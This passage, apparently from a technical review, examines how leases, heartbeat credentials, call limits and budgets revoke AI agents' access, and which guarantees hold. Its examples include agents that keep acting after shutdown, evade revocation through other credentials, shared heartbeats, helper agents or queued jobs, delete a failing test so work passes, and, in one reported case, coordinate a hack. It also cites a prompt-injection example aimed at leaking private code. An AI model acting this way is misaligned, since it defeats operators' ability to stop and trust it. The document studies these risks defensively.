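The service must have the right public key before a partition begins, or it will refuse everyone. The parent's private heartbeat key must stay secret, because a thief could sign heartbeats with it indefinitely. Deochake assumes the key is in a secure enclave, protected hardware from which software cannot copy it. HBHC derives the heartbeat key from the agent's identity key, so the identity key needs the same protection. An enclave might not be enough if an attacker controls the parent's software, since that software could have the enclave sign heartbeats for future intervals before the operator stops it. Even without an attacker, a heartbeat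 shows only that the signing program ran, not that anyone still approves of the work.

The published procedure for services also has a gap, because it rejects a heartbeat only if it is too old. HBHC has an optional stop message, which is a signed heartbeat with the highest possible interval number. A service following the procedure would always treat this message as fresh, so a child could present it indefinitely as proof of permission. Deochake's software prevents this by also rejecting heartbeats from future intervals, and other implementations need the same check.

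### Tests of HBHC

The table compares the longest time a child could keep running after its parent shuts down. The figures for the other methods are based on their usual settings.

| Method | Connected | During a partition |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token, a common web credential | 3,600 s | 3,600 s |
| Short-lived certificate | 300 s | 300 s |
| Published list of revoked credentials | 3,600 s | 3,600 s or more |
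| HBHC | 40 s | 40 s |

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds for HBHC with these settings. The claimed 90-fold improvement over OAuth compares HBHC's 40-second bound with a one-hour token, so it depends on the token's lifetime. A 40-second token would have the same bound, but every agent would have to contact the issuer at least every 40 seconds. HBHC's advantage is that services can check access without contacting an issuer.

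In a test with the language model GPT-4o-mini, five workers kept making tool calls after Deochake killed their parent. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds the test lasted. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 in an hour. With HBHC set to a 20-second bound, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards.

In another test, a worker had instructions to ignore authentication errors and carry on. A safeguard inside its own software failed to stop it, and it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With HBHC, services refused all 10 of the worker's attempts to continue. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, all 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds, and the bound was again 20 seconds.

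The checks add little delay. A complete round of signing and checking took 0.26 milliseconds in the faster of two implementations, and HBHC added 0.71 per cent to the time GPT-4o-mini agents needed for five tasks. Deochake ran the benchmarks on one workstation with simulated network faults, so they provide little evidence about heartbeat delivery across distant data centres. The bound rests on a written proof that no automatic tool has checked.

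### When heartbeats go missing

Liu and colleagues warn that a low count of calls after a shutdown can hide a loss of availability. A service that refused every request would also allow no such calls, so the number of healthy agents that HBHC stops is just as important.

Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals. When the network lost 10 per cent of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. A child normally loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which should happen about 0.01 per cent of the time. The higher figure may include requests from children that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. Reducing the maximum age from 30 to 10 seconds would halve the 40-second bound, but in the simulation it raised wrong refusals to 1.11 per cent.

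Real faults often stop many heartbeats at once. If the parent cannot reach its children for 40 seconds, they all lose access even though they are healthy, much as EC2's servers lost their leases together. A service cannot distinguish such a fault from a deliberate shutdown. Deochake considers this loss of access the right default for agents that could do irreversible harm, but calls it "unacceptable for mission-critical workflows".

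Sending heartbeats over two independent paths reduces the problem without extending the bound. A grace period also helps, but each extra interval adds 10 seconds to the bound. The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance and give them to its children, but three pre-signed heartbeats would let a child continue for up to 70 seconds after a shutdown instead of 40. Deochake argues that changing the parent's heartbeat key can cancel them, but services would then need to learn the new key over the network, which HBHC was meant to make unnecessary.

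### Limiting calls instead of seconds

A minute's delay in revoking access is a small risk when a person makes one request a second. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that an agent can do much more in that time. If an agent makes v calls a second and its lease lasts T seconds, it can make up to v × T more calls when its access is revoked just after a renewal. With a 60-second lease, that is up to 6,000 calls at 100 calls a second, or 600,000 at 10,000 calls a second.

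Parakhin's solution is a credential that permits a fixed number of calls. When the agent has used them up, it must ask the issuing authority for more. With a limit of 50, the agent can make at most 50 calls after revocation, however fast it makes them.

The model treats a credential as a cached copy of a permission. Revoking the permission changes the original and leaves the agent's copy out of date, like a V workstation's copy of a file that someone else has changed. Parakhin borrows four states from MESI, a protocol that keeps the caches of several processors consistent. An agent may hold a permission that it can pass on, hold one alone, share one with others, or hold no valid permission. The model also has states for a revocation that has not yet reached the agent, because unauthorised calls happen during that time.

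The theorem does not depend on the details of this comparison. Suppose the agent has made k of its n calls when the authority revokes the permission. The agent can make n − k more calls, which is at most n, and the authority then refuses to renew. A faster agent reaches that point sooner but cannot make more calls.

The limit applies to each permission separately, so 50 sub-agents each allowed 50 calls could make a total of 2,500 calls after a revocation.

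The proof also assumes that every call lowers the count. In Parakhin's simulator, each agent has its own counter, which a compromised agent could ignore, so a service or gateway should do the counting. If an agent can use one credential at several services, the services have to share a count, or each might allow 50 calls. HBHC doesn't need a shared count because every service can read its own clock.

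### When a call limit helps

A limit of 50 calls is stricter than a 60-second term only for agents that make more than about 0.83 calls a second. The five workers in Deochake's OAuth test averaged 0.78 calls a second each, so a 60-second term would have allowed each of them about 47 calls, nearly the same as the call limit. An agent that made one call an hour could use a revoked permission for two days before it reached the limit. Parakhin recommends call limits for agents that make more than about 10 calls a second.

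Parakhin simulated three situations, ten times each, in abstract time steps called ticks. In the first, one agent updated customer records at 100 calls a tick. In the second, set in a bank, ten slower agents passed payment permissions down a chain. In the third, a monitor detected a burst of activity and revoked access automatically. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls.

| Method | Customer records | Bank payments | Burst of activity |
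|---|---|---|---|
| Notify agents at once | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Make agents check regularly | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Call limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The customer-record results match the formulas exactly because the agent always made 100 calls a tick, so they confirm the arithmetic but add no independent evidence. Even when notification was sent immediately, the agent made 500 calls during the five ticks the message took to arrive.

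In the bank situation, the call limit did slightly worse than the lease. The agents were slow, and the 120-tick lease had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came. In the third situation, the lease never expired because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted 300. The call limit's reported 184-fold advantage comes largely from that choice of durations, and regular checks did better than the call limit.

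Lower limits require more checks with the authority. A limit of 50 requires a check for 2 per cent of calls, and a limit of 10 requires one for 10 per cent. The percentage increase in running time can be larger. If an ordinary call takes 10 milliseconds and a check takes 50 milliseconds, a limit of 50 adds 10 per cent to the running time and a limit of 10 adds 50 per cent. At a limit of 50, a thousand agents each making 100 calls a second would also send the authority 2,000 checks a second.

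A call limit also counts all calls equally. As Parakhin acknowledges, a hostile agent could use its remaining 50 calls for the most damaging actions available, and revoking access does not erase what the agent has already read.

### Shorter leases for riskier permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose shorter leases for more powerful permissions. An agent keeps a small basic set of permissions and leases others when a task needs them. The longest term is 60 minutes divided by a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative changes, so a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for read access, 20 for write access and just under 7 for administrative access.

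The grantor, a credential issuer outside the agent's control, gives out credentials that expire no later than the lease, so existing services can enforce the expiry. Stopping a parent agent does not end these leases early. At 100 calls a second, a 20-minute write lease would still allow 120,000 calls.

A budget can end leases sooner. Each leased permission uses up the budget at a rate that rises with the permission's power, with repeated requests, and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all permissions except the basic set. The agent can see these rates and return a permission early to save its budget.

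In an example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. It leases read access to a new private repository each minute until the rising cost prevents a ninth lease. After about 18 minutes the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight leases, 42 to 49 minutes before they would have expired. A separate rule bars any session that has combined untrusted text with private data from writing anywhere public, so the agent cannot publish the code. This rule still applies after the read leases end, since the agent may retain what it read.

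The figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether agents respond to the costs. Because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds, they recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

### A budget of protected actions

Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers agents that change while they hold a permission, for example by adding a tool or moving from testing code to releasing it. Its lease specifies a goal, a stage of the task, the resources the agent may use, and the kinds of effect it may have. The lease has no fixed term. It remains valid until the agent uses up a budget of protected actions (those whose effects the user wants to control), or until someone revokes or suspends it.

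The user sets a ceiling when granting the permission. An agent can earn wider permissions below the ceiling, perhaps by passing tests, but no evidence can raise the ceiling, because the agent may be able to produce that evidence itself. The user also lists which changes leave the permission in force, and any other change suspends it.

A monitor outside the agent checks every protected action and enforces the budget. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects always stay within a ceiling set by the user, because an action's effects fall within what the agent requested, the request falls within the agent's active permissions, and those permissions fall within the ceiling. The argument fails if the monitor misses a change, such as the agent adding a tool that sends test results to an outside server. If the monitor has no record of the tool, it checks only a request to run a local test and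 can approve the leak any number of times.

Sub-agents receive narrower leases, and none may have a larger budget than its parent. However, this rule does not subtract a child's budget from its parent's, so a parent with 50 actions could give 50 to each of ten children unless the user's delegation rules prevent it. The theorem limits the kinds of effect sub-agents can have but does not limit the total number of effects.

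Because the budget does not depend on time, an idle agent keeps its lease indefinitely, even if its supervisor falls silent. Zhang and Zhang note that a lease could have both a budget and a deadline. A lease that ended after 50 actions or 60 seconds, whichever came first, would limit both fast and slow agents. Zhang and Zhang have not tested their design.

### Healthy agents in a partition

The designs differ most in what a healthy agent can do when the network fails. Neither Parkinson and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhang discuss partitions, so the table's entries for their designs are inferred from the rules they give.

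| Design | Who enforces expiry | A healthy agent during a partition |
|---|---|---|
| HBHC | The service that receives the request | Loses access about 40 seconds after the parent's heartbeats stop arriving, even if it can still reach the service |
| Call limit | Whoever keeps the count, together with the authority that refuses a new allowance | Continues until it has used its remaining calls |
| Elastic least privilege | The issuer, through credentials that expire | Keeps its leased permissions until they expire, then has only its basic set |
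| Earned authority | The external monitor | Can continue without the user, but cannot take protected actions without the monitor |

An agent that makes 100 calls a second under a limit of 50 calls has to stop within half a second of losing contact with the authority, whereas a 60-second lease would let it continue through most short faults. A limit strict enough to contain a fast agent therefore also makes it more dependent on the network.

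Under elastic least privilege, an issuer that cannot reach the service may be unable to withdraw a permission early. An agent that has used up its budget could then keep operating until its credential expires, which may take up to an hour for read access.

### Work that has already left the agent

Ending an agent's access does not stop work it has already handed over. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. Another worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase because the queue has already accepted the job. Heartbeats and short leases limit how long the agent can create such jobs, but they do not affect jobs already accepted.

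Like the protocol for shared budgets, their solution combines a new epoch with evidence about earlier requests, and a timeout does not count as evidence. Here the epoch belongs to the operator's authority, and every service that could complete such work has to check it. In their tests, the late job went through in all three runs without this check, and the services rejected it in both runs that combined the check with the new epoch.

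When two operators share a worker, shutting down one operator's agents can also wrongly end work that the other has authorised. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing delegated permissions, requires an agent to stay active if it has another valid source of authority. HBHC ties each credential to one parent, so a shared worker would need a separate credential from each operator's agent and would have to use the right one for every request.

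## Which lease guarantees hold when the holder is an AI agent

Agent designs rely on leases for four guarantees. A right becomes available again after its holder stops renewing the lease, the grantor recognises one holder at a time, the resource rejects stale requests, and a revoked agent has only a limited time or number of actions left. All four hold for AI agents if the resource enforces them and the agent cannot reach it without being checked. However, a valid lease does not show that anyone still wants the agent's work, and its expiry does not stop work the agent has already handed off.

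### The right becomes available again

This guarantee depends on the grantor's clock and records, so it holds whether the silent holder is a file cache or a language model. Once the lease expires, the scheduler can offer the task to another agent. Reassigning the task does not recover any money the first agent may have spent, which Zhu and Wang's budget protocol accounts for.

An agent can also keep its lease without doing anything useful. Suppose an ordinary program runs the agent and sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. If the agent spends six hours repeating a test that cannot pass, the heartbeats continue and no other worker can take the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has workers renew their leases only while they make progress. This solves the problem if the scheduler can measure progress without relying on the agent's reports.

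Jarmak also warns against treating a timeout as a success. Suppose one agent must change a database's structure before another updates the program that uses it. If the first agent times out and the scheduler marks its step as finished, the second starts without the change it needs. The scheduler should record a failure and keep the second task blocked.

Taking over a file or network port from a silent agent needs more care than reassigning its task. In tests by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, a healthy task lost its protection when it missed a renewal, and they suggest considering the task's health before letting another agent displace it. But health checks can be wrong. A false report of failure exposes a working task to displacement, while an outdated report of good health lets a crashed task keep its resource longer.

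### One holder on record, several copies at work

The grantor's records can still name one holder at a time, but it is less clear what counts as one holder. An operator can start a second copy of an agent from a saved state that includes its credential, and both copies then present the same name and epoch. If worker B were copied this way, both copies could submit changes to W-311 at epoch 2, and the repository could not distinguish between them.

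Deochake tested a similar case by giving an attacker a sub-agent's private key and latest heartbeat. While the parent was running, services accepted both the real sub-agent and the attacker. Both lost access within 13.2 seconds of the parent's revocation. The heartbeat limited how long the attacker could use the stolen credentials, but until then two processes had been acting as one holder.

To prevent this, the grantor has to give every copy its own identity and raise the epoch whenever an agent restarts from a saved state, and the resource has to check which copy is making the request. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design that combines hierarchical revocation, an identity for each generation of an agent, and an allocation shared by the whole population. The design also replaces agents in a single step and prevents an agent restored to an earlier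 state from reusing old permissions.

An agent may also change while its name stays the same. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent permitted to diagnose a failed test. It might save text from an untrusted tool as a rule for future work, or replace a local test with one that uses the network. The operator might switch it to another language model. The lease is still valid after any of these changes, but the user never assessed the agent in its current form.

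The user's assessment can also become outdated when the agent moves from testing code to publishing it, even if the agent's software is identical. Zhang and Zhang therefore suspend the lease after any change that the user has not allowed in advance.

### The resource rejects stale requests

The guarantee provided by fencing tokens carries over best to AI agents because it does not depend on the holder's cooperation. A storage server that has received token 34 rejects token 33, whether the client is a program resuming after a pause or an agent following hostile instructions.

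Checking every route to a resource is harder when the lease holder is an agent. A V workstation could change a file only through the server, but a coding agent may have a repository token, a deployment key and command-line access to a build machine. If only the repository token depends on the lease, the agent could still change the code through the build machine after the lease expires. The operator has to find each route and either remove it or add a check to it.

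Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps information between sessions may also keep credentials that still work long after the user meant the access to end. An agent that can create new credentials poses the same problem. The issuer should make each new credential expire no later than the lease that allowed the agent to create it.

### Revocation leaves a limited time or number of actions

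A time limit requires a resource with a reasonably accurate clock, and a limit on actions requires a counter that the agent cannot alter. Both limits can contain an agent that ignores its instructions.

A time limit based on heartbeats also requires the parent's signing key to stay secret. If the key is stolen, each service will accept it until a revocation arrives over the network, so a partition may extend the thief's access indefinitely.

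A limit on total actions is harder to maintain when agents can create other agents. *ERC-8370*, a proposed standard for agent permissions on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a rule that counts each new agent's limit against its immediate parent's. This prevents a parent from giving its full limit to several children. But each child starts with nothing counted against its own limit, so it can pass the full amount on again. In a test with a limit of 100 at the top, three generations reached a combined limit of 300. *ERC-8370* now states that limiting the total requires counting each new agent's limit against those of all its ancestors.

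### A running process does not imply consent

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Suppose a principal asks an agent to book a hotel room, then books one herself by phone and forgets to cancel the request. The agent's process is still running and its heartbeats arrive on time, so its lease stays valid and it books a second room.

A heartbeat shows that a process is running and can reach the receiver, but not that the principal still wants the work or that the agent is following instructions. Deochake compares HBHC to a failure detector, which identifies processes that seem to have crashed. HBHC relies on a person or a separate monitor to notice harmful behaviour and stop the parent.

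An agent can also misuse permissions without exceeding them. For example, an agent allowed to edit tests could make a failing test pass by deleting the part that fails. Zhang and Zhang state that they prove limits on an agent's effects, but not that its actions serve the user's intent. Their monitor can also check whether an action fits the goal, but this may require a judgement about meaning, and a cautious check will sometimes reject useful work.

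Consent matters less for a file cache than for an agent, because a lease in the V system only allowed a workstation to keep using its copy of a file. An agent's task can be finished or become pointless before the lease expires. The grantor can refuse to renew the lease once someone has closed the task, but it cannot detect a change of mind that nobody has recorded.

### Work that continues outside the lease

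Work that an agent started may continue elsewhere even after an operator stops the agent. Zhu and Wang discuss MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. Both let a client ask to cancel a task, but an acknowledgement means only that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation, so the task may still finish. Revoking a token may also leave other tokens created with it valid.

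Checking each service separately can also miss a request. Suppose service P reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a purchase request, and service Q reports an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that request. Both reports were true when made, but the purchase can still go ahead.

Zhu and Wang's revocation protocol matches the messages that services have sent against those that other services have received. It can report that nothing can still act under the old permission, that some work is still active, or that the evidence is insufficient. If a service offers no reliable way to inspect, block or expire its jobs, and no proof that they have ended, the protocol cannot certify that all the work has stopped.

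The implementation gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, and a separate checker caught all 44 deliberate errors in the records. The tests support the protocol's logic, but because they did not use outside providers, they do not show how many real services could supply the evidence the protocol needs. Even a successful result does not undo a payment that a service has already accepted.

### Agents that work against the lease

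Gray and Cheriton expected holders to crash or lose contact, and their guarantee did not cover certain deceptive failures. An agent pursuing a goal may not fit that assumption. If a service refuses a request, the agent might try another credential or ask a second agent with a valid lease to make it. It might also queue a job shortly before its own lease expires. The agent may do these things to finish its task, without intending to break the rules.

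There is little direct evidence of how leases perform against such behaviour. Deochake tested a worker that had hostile instructions to ignore errors and continue, but no instruction to find another route, so the test covers persistence better than evasion.

Cooperating agents could defeat one of HBHC's controls. A parent can revoke a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But each heartbeat is calculated from the parent's key and the interval number, so every child receives the same one. Under the published procedure, another child could pass its copy to the revoked child, which could then continue working. Stopping the parent would still stop all its children, because they would have no new heartbeats to share.

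The parent could prevent this by signing a separate heartbeat for each child that includes the child's name, which services would have to check. Signing a heartbeat took a measured average of 0.052 milliseconds, so signing for 1,000 children would take about 52 milliseconds in each interval. That time seems modest, but the parent could no longer send the same heartbeat to every recipient.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, says it covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it does not show whether leases would have prevented or limited the attack.

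The replicas that grant leases can still use Paxos or Raft when a lease holder is hostile, as long as agents cannot alter the replicas. An agent with administrator rights on one replica could make it send different answers to different machines, which neither protocol is designed to tolerate. Operators could use a protocol that tolerates such Byzantine failures, but it is simpler to keep agents off the machines that grant their leases.

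### Who should renew the lease

Chubby and HBHC renew automatically while the relevant process is running. Nobody has to approve each renewal, so a long job can continue overnight or while its principal is travelling. If the process crashes, the right still becomes available again. But automatic renewal treats the principal's silence as consent, so an agent can keep renewing while it books a second hotel room or repeats a hopeless test.

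If the principal has to approve each renewal, the lease ends when she no longer wants the work or forgets about it. But an eight-hour job with 30-minute terms needs 15 renewals after the initial grant, or 750 if each of 50 sub-agents needs separate approval. Zhang and Zhang warn that repeated confirmations cause consent fatigue, in which people stop considering each request carefully. The principal could instead renew only the parent's lease, while automatic heartbeats renew the sub-agents' leases.

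A more serious objection is that the principal may be unreachable. She may be asleep, or a partition may be blocking her approval. The grantor cannot distinguish either case from a decision to stop the agent, just as the lock service could not determine whether worker A had crashed. Stopping the agent can then cause harm. If its lease expires while it is moving customer records between databases, both databases may be left incomplete.

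Giving the agent a more limited permission after a missed renewal could reduce this harm. For example, the agent might be allowed to finish or undo its current batch but not start another. The designer has to decide in advance which actions are safe to finish, and the resource has to enforce the limit.

*ERC-8370* proposes setting the length and number of an agent's lease periods when the agent is created. With six periods of 10 minutes, the agent can run for at most an hour. A guardian can approve or refuse the next period but cannot extend the total. The contract already had a setting that required a lease, but the software stored the setting without acting on it. Adding a renewal function would have weakened the design's main rule that permissions can become narrower but never wider.

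This prevents an agent from earning more time through good performance. If the agent needs more than an hour, someone has to create a new agent with a new grant, which leaves a visible record of the decision. However, somebody has to estimate the length of the task in advance. A repair that takes 70 minutes would lose its permission after 60, even if the principal wanted it to continue and everyone could still communicate.

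The proposal leaves open whether some deployments need an adjustable limit, whether the guardian should have any discretion over renewal, and whether different renewal times for parents and children could create a loophole. For example, a parent might have three 10-minute periods, ending at 10, 20 and 30 minutes. At 5 minutes, it creates a child with three 7-minute periods, ending at 12, 19 and 26 minutes. The child's periods are shorter and its final deadline is earlier, but if the guardian refuses the parent's first renewal, the child still has 2 minutes left and might even be able to renew. To close this loophole, the service would have to check that every ancestor's current period is still valid, not just compare the final deadlines.

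The methods can be combined. Automatic renewal up to a fixed end seems a reasonable default for work that is easy to undo, because a brief loss of contact with the principal doesn't stop the work. Before an agent releases software or makes a large payment, an explicit decision is more likely to be worth the delay. These judgements rest on the designs, since neither Deochake nor *ERC-8370* measures how often people miss renewals or how much harm the interruptions cause.

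The table compares the guarantees with other things people may expect from a lease.

| Guarantee or expectation | Assumption | Verdict for AI agents | What must be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right becomes available again after silence | The grantor's clock and records keep working | Holds for the right, but not for money already spent | A limit on renewals without progress, and a health check before takeover |
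| The grantor recognises one holder at a time | Each holder has a distinct identity | Holds in the records, but copies may share an identity | A new identity for each copy, a new epoch after each restart, and rules for when changes suspend the lease |
| The resource rejects stale requests | It checks each request as it acts, on every route | Holds even if the agent does not cooperate | Checks on every route, and expiry dates on credentials the agent creates |
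| Time or actions after revocation are limited | Clocks, keys and counters are reliable | Holds for new requests | Protected keys and counters, and limits charged to every ancestor |
| The principal still wants the work | A running process implies consent | Does not hold | Explicit decisions for risky actions, and a fixed end to the lease |
| The agent follows its instructions | Valid permissions imply acceptable behaviour | Does not hold | Independent monitoring and evaluation of the work |
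| Expiry stops all related work | No work or permission remains outside the lease | Does not hold | Checks on queued jobs, copies, sub-agents and other credentials |
| The holder stops when its lease expires | It cooperates with the protocol | Unsafe to assume | Enforcement that neither the agent nor its helpers can alter or bypass |
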